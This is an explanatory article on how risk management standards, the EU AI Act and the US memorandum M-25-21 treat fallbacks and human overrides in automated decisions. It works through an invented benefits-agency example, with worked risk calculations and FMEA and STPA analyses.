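# Fallback and human override in automated decisions: what risk management standards require

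## What are fallbacks and human overrides, and how does risk management lead to them?

An automated decision system is a computer system whose output decides, or largely determines, a matter affecting a person, such as whether they get a benefit, a loan, a job or a medical treatment. Organisations that use such systems usually keep another way of deciding in reserve. A fallback is what the decision process does instead when the system cannot or must not decide. It may pass the case to an official, hold it until missing data arrive, or apply a simple rule fixed in advance. A human override occurs when a person disregards, replaces, reverses or stops the system's output. Passing a single case to a person for decision, which practitioners call a referral, is a fallback; if that person sees the system's proposed answer and decides otherwise, this is also an override. Organisations establish where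 they need fallbacks and overrides through risk management, the organised work of finding out what can go wrong and deciding what to do about it.

In an invented example, a benefits agency uses a system that decides 10,000 claims a month and gets 3% of them wrong, which is 300 wrong decisions a month, or 3,600 a year. The system approves some people who do not qualify and refuses some who do, and a refusal can leave a household without income. A software company developed the system and supplies it under its own name, so under EU law the company is the provider. The agency uses the system under its own authority, so it is the deployer. If the agency had commissioned the system and put it into service under its own name, it would be both.

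Most of the remaining vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for standards writers, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. In the agency's system, a hazard might be a payroll record that runs six weeks late, so that a claimant who has lost a job still appears to earn a wage. A hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to a hazard, such as when a household with no savings has a claim that depends on that record. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228), a draft European standard of May 2026, defines harm in the context of AI as injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A risk control is a measure that reduces a risk or keeps it within set limits, and residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls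 are in place.

ISO/IEC break the probability of harm down further, into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Some assumed figures show why this is useful. Suppose 100 of the 300 monthly errors are wrong refusals, 40 of those affect households with no other income, and half of the 40 are corrected before the rent is due. The system then causes 20 households a month to miss the rent. A fallback that sends every proposed refusal of a household without other income to a caseworker makes the hazardous event less likely, because the caseworker can stop a wrong refusal before it goes out. An emergency payment during an appeal limits the harm after a wrong refusal has gone out. If caseworkers caught 30 of the 40 errors, which may be a generous assumption, ten wrong refusals would still go out, and the residual risk would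 be five households a month missing the rent.

### From criteria to a fallback, step by step

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, gives the most general description of the process. It is guidance for any organisation and any activity, and is binding only where another rule or a contract requires it. CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), the European edition of the guidance standard ISO/IEC 23894, follows the same sequence of clauses and adds advice for organisations that develop or use AI.

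The sequence in ISO (2018) starts with scope, context and criteria. The agency states what it is assessing (the claims system, with the staff and data around it), which objectives are at stake, and how much risk, and of what type, it may take in pursuing them. It also sets out how to measure likelihood and consequences, how to handle several risks that occur together, and what capacity it has. The choice of criteria matters a great deal because "no more than 3% of decisions wrong" and "no eligible household without income for more than five working days through our error" are both usable criteria, but the system meets the first and could still fail the second every week.

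Context includes the agency's own staff. CEN-CENELEC's AI guidance lists, among internal factors, the deskilling and loss of expertise that can follow when AI systems increasingly support human decisions. An agency that plans to fall back on caseworkers needs caseworkers who can still decide a claim unaided. The guidance also suggests comparing an AI system with the arrangement it replaces, including the risks that move from one to the other. For example, an error rate of 3% is an improvement if caseworkers used to get 5% of claims wrong, but not if they got 1% wrong.

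In risk identification, the next step, the agency finds and describes what might help or hinder its objectives, whether or not it controls the source. It lists the late payroll record, even though that record belongs to employers or the tax office. It also lists the assumptions of the people who draw up the list and a change in benefit law that the system's training data do not cover.

In the analysis, the agency works out how likely each event is, how severe its consequences are, how quickly they unfold, how events connect, and how well the existing controls work. It needs to look beyond monthly averages for these connections. An appeals desk can absorb 300 errors scattered over a month, but the same number in one morning, after a faulty data transfer, would swamp it, even though the monthly error rate would be identical. ISO also warns that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify,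 which is a particular problem when the consequences are severe, and recommends combining techniques in such cases.

Evaluation then compares these results with the criteria. The agency may decide to do nothing further, consider treatment, analyse the risk further, maintain its existing controls, or reconsider the objective. For instance, it might conclude that it should not have promised to decide every claim within 24 hours.

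Treatment is the step at which a fallback enters. ISO list seven options, which an organisation may combine:

| Treatment option | What the agency could do |
|---|---|
| Avoid the risk by not starting or continuing the activity | Bar the system from refusing claims and leave all refusals to caseworkers |
| Take or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity | Let the system decide a further class of claims to shorten waiting times |
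| Remove the risk source | Replace the late payroll record with one that employers update daily |
| Change the likelihood | Refer doubtful claims to a caseworker before any decision goes out |
| Change the consequences | Pay a provisional sum while a caseworker checks the refusal |
| Share the risk | Have the provider bear part of the cost of errors under the contract |
| Retain the risk by informed decision | Accept small errors in the amount paid and correct them the next month |

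A fallback changes the likelihood of a wrong decision if it operates before the decision takes effect, and the consequences if it operates afterwards, although the word "fallback" does not appear among the options. The same is true of overrides. A caseworker who replaces a proposed refusal prevents it, while one who reverses a refusal already sent shortens the time a family goes without money. Barring the system from issuing refusals avoids the risk of automated refusal, though caseworkers will also make errors. Product-safety standards rank the kinds of control by preference, whereas under ISO 31000 the organisation weighs the benefits of each option against its costs, effort and disadvantages, taking account of its obligations and its stakeholders' views.

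After choosing a treatment option, the agency also needs a plan that records why it chose the measure, who approves it and who carries it out, what resources it takes "including contingencies", how to measure its performance, and when each action is due. Contingencies are difficult to plan when the measure is referral to caseworkers. The plan has to cover a day when referrals jump from 30 to 300, because the system has probably failed that day.

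A fallback can also do harm. ISO warns that a treatment may not produce the expected outcome and may introduce new risks, and ISO and IEC tell drafters of safety standards to make sure that a measure against one risk does not create another, intolerable one. Suppose the agency refers 600 claims a month to caseworkers who can decide only 400. The queue grows by 200 claims a month, and a household that is waiting has no more income than one that has been refused. The agency therefore has to reassess the risk with the fallback in place, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and treat it further if it is not.

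Monitoring and review take place at every stage, and named people are responsible for them. They are especially important for a control that may go unused for months. If referrals fall from 600 a month to 100, the system may have improved or the trigger for referral may have stopped working, and the agency cannot tell which from the count alone.

The agency also consults people and keeps records throughout the process. ISO distinguishes communication, which promotes understanding of a risk, from consultation, which obtains feedback for use in decisions. In the AI guidance, CEN-CENELEC points out that people affected by automated decisions can help identify where human oversight is needed. For example, the agency's software team does not know how many days rent can go unpaid before a tenant gets an eviction notice, but a tenants' advice service may. Records let managers and others see which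 risks the agency has accepted and why. The steps are listed in order, but the process is iterative, and a finding at any stage can lead the agency to revisit its criteria.

### Risk to an organisation and risk to people

So far "risk" has had two meanings. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be positive, negative or both, and its guidelines concern risks that organisations face. Product-safety risk management starts with the people a product might hurt. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the standard ISO 14971 for manufacturers of medical equipment and software, sets out such a process and excludes business risk management. CEN-CENELEC based the draft for AI systems on the same principles, for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and state that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

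The two traditions are easy to confuse because both have an organisation identify risks, analyse them, compare them with criteria, act on them and monitor the result. CEN-CENELEC acknowledge in a note to the AI guidance that the differing definitions can often cause confusion in practice. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the product-safety definition, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out. The paper also finds shortcomings in using product standards and conformity marks to protect fundamental rights.

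For example, a parent of two who lost a job five weeks ago and has no savings files a claim. The system refuses the claim because the payroll record is late and still shows a full wage. Six weeks later, the agency corrects the decision on appeal and pays the arrears in full.

An assessor who follows ISO 31000 looks at the effect on the agency's objectives. If those are accurate spending, prompt decisions and a balanced budget, the refusal has led to one appeal, one late payment and a small chance of bad publicity. The assessor might rate this 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the agency could reasonably retain the risk. For the budget alone, the refusal counts as a favourable deviation, because the agency kept the money for six more weeks.

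An assessor who follows the draft prEN 18228 considers the risk to the family. The draft specifies that interference with a right can be economic or psychological and requires no material detriment, so paying the full arrears does not undo it. People who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood can belong to a vulnerable group, and the draft mentions job loss as one of the temporary circumstances. Whether this refusal interferes with a fundamental right is a legal question. If it does, or if six weeks without money damage someone's health, the severity is high. The assessor should then use the probability of harm for such households, which the average over 10,000 claims can hide. Fewer responses are suitable too, because a contract that makes the provider pay for errors shares the agency's risk but leaves the family's unchanged.

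Which automated decisions risk management covers depends largely on how harm is defined. ISO 14971 defines harm as damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. Under that definition, six weeks without income would count only if it led to such damage, for example illness. CEN-CENELEC added interference with fundamental rights, so a method developed for physical products can also be applied to decisions about benefits, loans and jobs.

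Organisations that follow ISO 31000 should still consider the family, because they should take account of their obligations, stakeholders' views and consequences for people outside the organisation. They should also justify treatments on more than economic grounds. An agency that adopts "no eligible household goes without income through our error" as an objective will rate the refusal almost as severely as the product-safety assessor does. But ISO 31000 leaves the agency to choose that objective, whereas the draft standard includes harm to people in its definition of risk. The draft also leaves providers a large choice, because CEN-CENELEC require them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but do not specify an acceptable level. Two providers could therefore reach different verdicts on the same five households a month.

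The traditions also address different organisations. The draft prEN 18228 is for providers. A provider can build the referral function and the means of override into the software and tell the agency which risk remains. The agency inherits that residual risk and has to supply caseworkers with the time and authority they need. If the agency assesses only the risk to its own objectives and scores a wrong refusal at 2 out of 5, it will have little reason to pay for them.

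## Which standards and rules apply, and how binding are they?

An organisation can ignore guidance without penalty, but it can be penalised for breaking the law. Meeting the requirements of some standards can earn it a certificate, and following a harmonised standard can give it a legal advantage in the EU. The benefits agency and its software provider currently face more guidance than law on fallbacks and overrides. From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require providers to build a means of override into systems like theirs, but the European standards on risk management and human oversight are still drafts. A White House memorandum with looser wording set an earlier deadline of April 2026 for US federal agencies.

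### Guidance and certification

ISO 31000 is written for any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894 for organisations that work with AI. Both consist of recommendations, so they contain no requirements for an auditor to check an organisation against. Neither obliges an agency to have a fallback or an override, even if the agency concludes from its own criteria that it needs one.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, publishes another voluntary document, the AI Risk Management Framework, for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It groups the work into four functions:

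- **Govern** covers policies, responsibilities and training. The benefits agency would decide here who has the authority to switch the system off.
- **Map** establishes what the system is for, in what setting it operates and whom it may affect. The agency would record that some claimants have no savings and depend on a prompt decision.
- **Measure** covers testing and tracking the risks, for example the rate of wrong refusals among those claimants.
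- **Manage** covers ranking the risks and acting on them. The agency might refer refusals to caseworkers and stop the system if the error rate passes a set limit.

Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, comes closer to naming fallbacks and overrides than the ISO guidance does. Its desired outcomes include defined processes for human oversight, a system that can fail safely, and mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use. An accompanying Playbook suggests actions for each outcome, and NIST says organisations may use as many or as few as they like. At the end of August 2026, NIST was still revising version 1.0 and planned to update the Playbook afterwards, so any earlier report that version 2.0 had been published is wrong.

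ISO/IEC is also preparing international guidance specifically on human oversight. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), numbered 42105, covers human control and monitoring in all types of organisation and throughout a system's life. It extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. A 12-week ballot on the draft began on 24 November 2025, and the Serbian standards institute still listed the project at that stage in April 2026. The document would not be binding even if published, because it contains only guidance.

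ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, sets requirements against which an independent body can audit and certify organisations that provide or use AI. They must assess AI risks, choose how to treat them, assess the system's impact on people, and justify which of the standard's listed controls they apply or leave out. Its guidance mentions human reviewers with authority to override a system, but an organisation with a good enough reason for leaving out a control can still be certified. Certification therefore shows that an agency has a process for managing AI, but not that a caseworker reviews any particular refusal.

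However, if the agency makes certification a condition of purchase, a provider that loses its certificate is in breach of contract, even if the law does not require certification.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, binds providers and deployers, and member states must lay down penalties for infringing it. Providers of high-risk systems must run a risk management process (Article 9) and design the system so that overseers can disregard or reverse its output, or stop it (Article 14). They must also make the system resilient to errors and faults. The Act suggests backup and fail-safe plans as one way to do this but does not require them (Article 15). Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

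Most of the decisions considered here are high-risk because of what the system is used for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples including CV-sorting software, credit scoring and certain systems that control access to essential public services. Annex III of the Act lists such uses, including evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits. AI can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.

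The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the high-risk rules to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned, and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. A hospital whose treatment software counts as a high-risk medical device would therefore have eight months longer to comply than the benefits agency. Its duties may also be narrower, because the Commission can limit specific requirements of the AI Act, including those on oversight, where product law already protects people equally well. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

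Systems already in use get more time. If the agency's system goes into service before 2 December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, the agency and the provider have until 2 August 2030 to comply, the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. A bank whose credit-scoring system meets the same two conditions has no deadline.

The grace period depends on when the first unit of a type and model entered the EU market or went into service, as the European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals. A provider that supplies one agency in November 2027 could therefore supply the same model to a second agency in 2029, and both agencies would have until August 2030. A significant design change ends the grace period. The rule spares providers from rebuilding working systems, but it may also discourage them from redesigning an old system to give caseworkers a better override.

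Some duties apply already. Providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems, including overseers, although under the 2026 amendments they need not guarantee any specific level. The General Data Protection Regulation, which the AI Act leaves in place, also has rules on decisions based solely on automated processing. An agency that waits until 2027 to consider human intervention could therefore be breaking the law before then.

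### Harmonised standards

The AI Act's timetable has been delayed partly because its standards are late. Article 14 requires effective human oversight but does not specify, for example, what a caseworker's screen must show or how quickly a stop function must work. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards translate such legal requirements into technical specifications. Providers can choose whether to use these standards.

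The European Commission requests a standard, and two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, draft it through a joint committee. National standards bodies comment on the draft during the enquiry stage. The Commission reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider that follows the standard complies with the legal requirements it covers. A provider that does not use the standard must show compliance another way. The supplier of the benefits system, for example, could have to argue from first principles that its referral function satisfies Article 14, while a competitor can point to the clauses it has met.

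In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025, but they missed both dates, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, when the briefing was last updated, one standard for high-risk systems had appeared in the Official Journal and the rest were still in development.

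That standard is EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, lists 14 October 2026 as the date it took effect as a harmonised standard. The standard is for providers and supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires them to have a quality management system. The October 2025 draft, part of which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has clauses on design, validation, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

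A provider that follows EN 18286 can show that it has a procedure for dealing with, for example, a fault in the referral function, but whether that function was adequate is a matter for the standards on risk management and human oversight. The benefits agency cannot rely on EN 18286 for its duties as a deployer, although it could use the standard if it developed its own system and so became a provider. The draft includes a comparison with ISO/IEC 42001, which should save certified organisations some work, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

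The two standards that matter most for fallbacks and overrides are prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18229-3 on human oversight. Both are still drafts, as the prefix "pr" indicates. DIN, the German standards body, held its public enquiry on the oversight draft from 7 August to 7 October 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Its enquiry on the risk management draft, which came from CEN-CENELEC, ran from 11 September to 11 November. Neither draft gives a presumption of conformity. A provider can use them now as an indication of what the final standards will require, but either may still change.

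EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry draft to the Official Journal. If the other two standards took as long from the start of their German enquiries, the Commission would cite them in August and September 2027. Providers would then have between two and four months to adapt before the rules apply to benefit systems. The dates in the amended AI Act are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are not ready.

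Faster publication can also leave flaws in a standard. A draft normally goes to a formal vote after the enquiry, once the committee has dealt with the comments. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional, temporary measure that lets an AI standard skip this vote if the enquiry's outcome is positive. The committee then addresses the comments in the next version. If it did this with the oversight standard, a weakness that commentators had found in the override requirements could remain in the first published version, and providers that followed it would still have the presumption of conformity once the Commission had cited it.

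Access to the process is a further concern, because many providers will in practice use these standards to decide what counts as an adequate override. DIN sells the risk management draft from €173.40 and the oversight draft from €105.20, which a software company can easily afford but a tenants' advice service perhaps cannot. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026, published on 27 November).

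### The US memorandum M-25-21

US federal agencies have their own rules. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, set minimum practices for AI defined in it as high-impact. Russell Vought issued it on 3 April 2025 as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run.

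The memorandum binds the agencies that use AI, whether they build it or buy it. It does not cover national security systems, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices. It also does not cover state and local governments, even where they run benefit programmes. It creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot rely on it alone to demand a human review.

AI is high-impact when its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to credit or employment, access to critical government services, or health and safety. Agencies must presume that certain uses meet this definition, including deciding applications for critical federal benefits, determining whether someone remains eligible, and detecting benefit fraud. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the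 definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

Human oversight does not take a system out of the category. The practices still apply if caseworkers sign off every refusal but the system's output is the principal basis for it. However, the memorandum does not count software as AI if only human-written rules define its behaviour, so an agency could automatically refuse thousands of claims under a badly written rule without having to follow any of the practices.

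For high-impact AI, agencies must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor performance, train operators and take feedback from users and the public. The duties that bear most directly on fallbacks and overrides are these:

| Subject | What the agency must do | Qualification in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Ensure oversight, intervention and accountability | "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
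| Fail-safe | Give the AI function a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm | "When practicable and consistent with existing agency practices" |
| Review and appeal | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "when appropriate" |
| Discontinuation | Safely stop using AI that does not comply with the minimum practices | None, apart from the exemption for pilots and the waivers described below |

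The qualifications give agencies a lot of discretion, some of it reasonable. Vought gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm and so cannot wait for a person's approval. But the memorandum does not define a "timely" review, and the difference between five days and six weeks matters to a family without income. An agency may also extend an existing appeals process to AI decisions. This is efficient if the process works well, but a process that already has a long queue would be of little help.

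The impact assessment provides a partial check. It must compare the AI with the agency's existing process, and someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The official who accepts the risk must sign it, so that person is on record if a fallback turns out to be inadequate.

The duty to stop using a system is firmer. Agencies had until 3 April 2026, 365 days from the date of the memorandum, to document that they had implemented the practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. They also need a plan for taking a system out of use when it performs below an appropriate level, and must stop using it altogether if they cannot adequately reduce the risk.

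This makes a fallback necessary in practice, although the memorandum does not require agencies to keep enough staff to provide one. If the invented benefits agency were subject to these rules and its caseworkers could decide only 400 claims a month, switching off the system would leave 9,600 claims a month undecided. Such an agency would have a strong incentive to find that its system complies.

The agency could also seek a waiver. Its chief AI officer may waive one or more of the practices for a specific system. The officer must first determine in writing, based on a risk assessment, that compliance would leave people's safety or rights less protected overall, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency might argue that a large backlog is such an impediment. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it, recertify it every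 year, and publish a summary with the reasons where the law allows. These are real constraints, but the officer who grants waivers is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and does not need OMB's approval first.

Pilot programmes are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The memorandum does not specify a maximum number of cases or months for a pilot.

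OMB memorandum M-25-21 sets no expiry date for the minimum practices, and agencies must submit compliance plans every two years until 2036. But OMB can replace the memorandum without new legislation, and M-25-21 itself replaced one that was about a year old, so an agency should confirm that it is still in force before relying on it.

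## How are the risks that call for a fallback found?

An organisation finds these risks by tracing how an ordinary event, such as a late record, could lead to harm. It then looks for points where a caseworker or a simple rule could interrupt that sequence. Lists of common causes help start the search, and two engineering methods make it more thorough. The organisation should also analyse its fallbacks and overrides in the same way.

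### From hazard to harm

In the draft prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC connect a hazard to a harm by way of a risk scenario and a hazardous situation. A risk scenario, in the ordinary sense of the words, is the course of events that exposes people to the hazard and can end in harm. For the parent of two whose claim the system wrongly refused, the chain looks like this:

| Link | In the benefits system |
|---|---|
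| Hazard | The payroll record runs six weeks late and still shows a wage that has ended |
| Risk scenario | The parent loses a job and claims five weeks later. The system reads the old record without comparing its date with the date of the job loss, and no rule refers the claim to a caseworker |
| Hazardous situation | A household without savings has a claim that depends on the late record |
| Harm | The refusal goes out, and six weeks without income damage someone's health or interfere with a fundamental right |

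The scenario is the most useful link for designing a fallback because it includes a condition that software can check. For example, if an agency knows that its system refuses eligible people when a payroll record is older than the job loss, it can refer those claims for human review. If it knows only that the system "sometimes refuses eligible people", it can't tell which claims to refer.

The medical-device standard ISO 14971 offers a way to put numbers on such a chain. It splits the probability of harm into the probability that a hazardous situation arises (P1) and the probability that this situation then leads to harm (P2). Suppose that 60 of the agency's 10,000 monthly claims come from households without savings and depend on a late record. The system wrongly refuses 24 of them, and 12 households miss the rent before anyone corrects the decision. If a missed rent payment counts as the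 harm, then:

P1 × P2 = 60/10,000 × 12/60 = 0.6% × 20% = 0.12%

A daily payroll feed would lower P1, because fewer claims would depend on an old record. Referral would lower P2. If it stopped 20 of the 24 refusals, and half of the remaining four led to a missed payment, P2 would fall from 20% to about 3%.

The calculation gives a number of households but does not measure the harm they suffer. CEN-CENELEC note that severity does not have to be a number. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the same tension in the Act, which defines risk with a quantitative formula but also covers harm to abstract things such as the right to human dignity. The agency therefore has to describe severity partly in words.

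A risk assessment also has to describe the people affected and the controls already in place. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) builds risk scenarios from four elements: the hazard, who is exposed to it, what makes them vulnerable, and the response. The same late record may delay one claimant by a week and cause another to lose their home. The response includes preventive measures, so an assessor who examines only the software, and not the caseworkers and the appeals desk, misses part of the scenario.

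The European drafts differ slightly on when a cyber threat counts as a hazard. In prEN 18228, it can be a hazard or the cause of one. A companion draft on logging, part 1 of the series that includes the human oversight draft DIN put out for comment, counts threats to the AI system as hazards only if they are themselves a source of harm. A provider can satisfy both drafts by tracing an attack through to its effect on the claimant. For example, someone alters the payroll records, the system reads them, and a household loses its income.

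### What the AI Act and the guidance ask for

Article 9(2) of the AI Act sets out four steps for providers of high-risk systems, which they must repeat throughout the system's life:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when the system serves its intended purpose.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in that use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
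3. Evaluate other risks that come to light in data from monitoring after the system is on the market.
4. Adopt appropriate and targeted measures against the risks from the first step.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. For example, the provider of the benefits system cannot hire caseworkers for the agency, but it can tell the agency how many referrals to expect.

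prEN 18228 repeats the Act's position that the intended purpose depends on the provider's technical documentation, sales materials and statements as well as the instructions for use. If the provider advertises decisions "without staff involvement" in its brochure, it should assess that use, even if the manual requires caseworkers to check every refusal.

Misuse can be intentional or unintentional, and it includes foreseeable interaction with other systems. Caseworkers short of time might approve every proposed refusal without opening the file, which calls for a better review process. A manager might use the eligibility score to choose people for fraud investigations, although nobody tested it for that purpose. This calls for a limit on access. Another AI system might summarise claimants' letters and leave out the sentence about the lost job, so the process needs a way to send the original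 letter to a caseworker.

The Act does not list the causes a provider should look for. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the risk analysis under Article 9 to clauses of ISO/IEC 23894, and CEN-CENELEC's edition of that guidance has an annex of common risk sources. Slides from an ISO and IEC workshop in November 2022 name seven. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), the Indian edition of ISO/IEC 42001, gives a short description of each. In the benefits system they might appear as follows:

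| Risk source | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Complexity of the environment | Claimants have several jobs, move between countries or share custody of children |
| Lack of transparency and explainability | A caseworker cannot see that the refusal rests on an old wage |
| Level of automation | Refusal letters go out overnight, when nobody is on duty |
| Machine learning | The training data contain few self-employed claimants |
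| Hardware | The model behaves differently after a move to new servers |
| System life cycle | The provider updates the model but not the referral rule |
| Technology readiness | Performance drifts in a new system, or staff become complacent about an old one |

These entries are prompts, and most are too general to serve as hazards. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) treats hazards and threats as two types of risk source, each with the potential to cause harm. The agency can use "level of automation" in its analysis only when someone adds what happens overnight and to whom. The list is also open-ended, and organisations must decide which sources are relevant to them.

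Under the Map function in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), organisations document a system's purpose and setting, the assumptions behind it, its "knowledge limits", how people will use and oversee its output, and the financial and other harm its errors could cause. They estimate the likelihood and magnitude of each impact from sources such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and outside feedback. They should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

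Knowledge limits are particularly useful for identifying cases that need a fallback. If the provider trained the system only on people with one employer, its training doesn't cover a courier who works through five apps. The agency can then set a rule that refers every claim with more than two sources of earnings to a person. NIST also recommends contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party data or AI systems, which would cover the payroll feed if the agency rates it as high-risk.

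NIST warns that people responsible for one part of an AI system often cannot see the other parts. The provider may not know when rent is due, and the agency may not know that the model treats a blank income field as zero. Each could complete its own analysis and still miss a risk that arises from the two facts together, which is one reason to consult people outside the project.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

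Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, since the US military issued a procedure for it in 1949. The analyst divides the system into parts and asks of each how it could fail, what would follow, and how anyone would notice. A few lines for the benefits system might read:

| Part | How it could fail | Effect | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll feed | Sends no records overnight | People with wages appear to have none, and the system approves their claims | Hold new claims until the feed returns |
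| Record matching | Attaches a namesake's wage to a claim | Wrong refusal | Refer claims when name, birth date and address do not all agree |
| Learned model | Misjudges a type of household that was rare in training | The same wrong refusal for many similar households | Refer unfamiliar claims |
| Referral queue | Loses a claim during transfer | No decision | Alert a supervisor after three days without a decision |

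Many analysts score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores. Matching a person to the wage of someone with the same name might score 8 × 3 × 7 = 168, and a missing data feed 4 × 5 × 1 = 20, so the agency would deal with the matching error first. However, the scores are only rankings, and multiplying them can mislead. A failure that could make a family lose its home might score 9 × 2 × 2 = 36, and an agency that went by the totals would deal with it after a moderate nuisance that scored 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

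FMEA is good at finding broken parts, but harm can also occur when every part works as designed. If employers have six weeks to report wages, a record can be five weeks out of date and still meet the tax office's deadline. The feed delivers it and the system reads it without error. An analyst looking for failures could therefore miss the record that led to the parent being refused.

### System-theoretic process analysis

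Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents of this kind. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what. Managers set rules for caseworkers, caseworkers can override the claims system, and the system determines what claimants receive. Information flows back through screens, alerts and appeals. For each command in the diagram, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for too short or too long a time.

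Leveson uses "hazard" for a dangerous state of the whole system, such as one in which an eligible household has no income. In prEN 18228, a late record can itself be a hazard. An agency that uses both definitions should keep a separate list of hazards for each.

The override is a command too, so the analyst can put it through the same questions:

| Question | Unsafe override in the benefits system |
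|---|---|
| Withheld? | A caseworker lets a refusal stand although it rests on an old wage |
| Given when it should not be? | A caseworker replaces a correct approval with a refusal |
| Too early, too late or out of order? | A caseworker reverses a refusal an hour after the monthly payment run, and the family waits another month |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long? | A supervisor lifts a hold on refusals before the payroll feed is repaired, or leaves it on for weeks afterwards while claims pile up |

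The analyst then looks for reasons. A caseworker may let the refusal stand because the screen shows the amount of the wage but not its date. Or the caseworker may override the refusal correctly, but after the letter has gone to the printer. Either can happen without any part of the system breaking. The first finding leads to a change in the screen, and the second to an added delay between the decision and the letter.

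STPA does not calculate how often the problems it finds occur, so the agency still needs figures from elsewhere to decide which to fix first. The agency can use STPA to find unsafe combinations of people and software, and FMEA to check the components. The agency's or the provider's criteria, not these methods, determine how much remaining risk is acceptable.

### Hazards that fallbacks and overrides create

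A fallback may exist on paper but lack the staff to run it, especially if caseworkers already have other work. Suppose a faulty data transfer spoils about 1,500 claims, three days' worth, and caseworkers have to decide them all by hand. If they can decide 400 claims a month and routine referrals already account for 300 of those, they would need 15 months to clear the backlog.

A backup can fail even with enough staff if it uses the same data as the main system. Caseworkers who telephone the former employer might correct nine in ten of the 24 refusals caused by a late payroll record, leaving two or three. If they consult the same payroll record instead, they will probably confirm all 24. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault disables both the system and its backup. A simple rule that compares wages with an income limit has the same weakness if it reads the same record.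 To find such cases, the agency can trace each fallback to its data sources and check which ones the main system also uses.

An override also lets people discriminate. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 50 claimants with local surnames and 50 with foreign ones, and caseworkers reverse 60% of the first group's refusals but only 30% of the second's. Twenty people in the first group and 35 in the second remain without benefits. The total has fallen from 100 to 55, so the override looks successful overall, but it has introduced an inequality that was not in the system's output. An FMEA of the override button would not reveal this problem. In prEN 18228, foreseeable misuse covers the behaviour of all relevant types of user, whether intentional or not, so a provider that follows the draft would have to consider prejudiced caseworkers as well as careless ones.

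Alarm failures are harder to notice. The system may detect a sudden rise in refusals on a Friday evening but send the warning to a supervisor who no longer works there, so the refusals continue until Monday. The logging draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so the agency could log a missing reply to the alarm. It could also have the system hold all refusals if nobody responds within 30 minutes. Where harm is irreversible, as an eviction may be, the draft requires providers to arrange for logs to last until someone can identify the harm and its cause.

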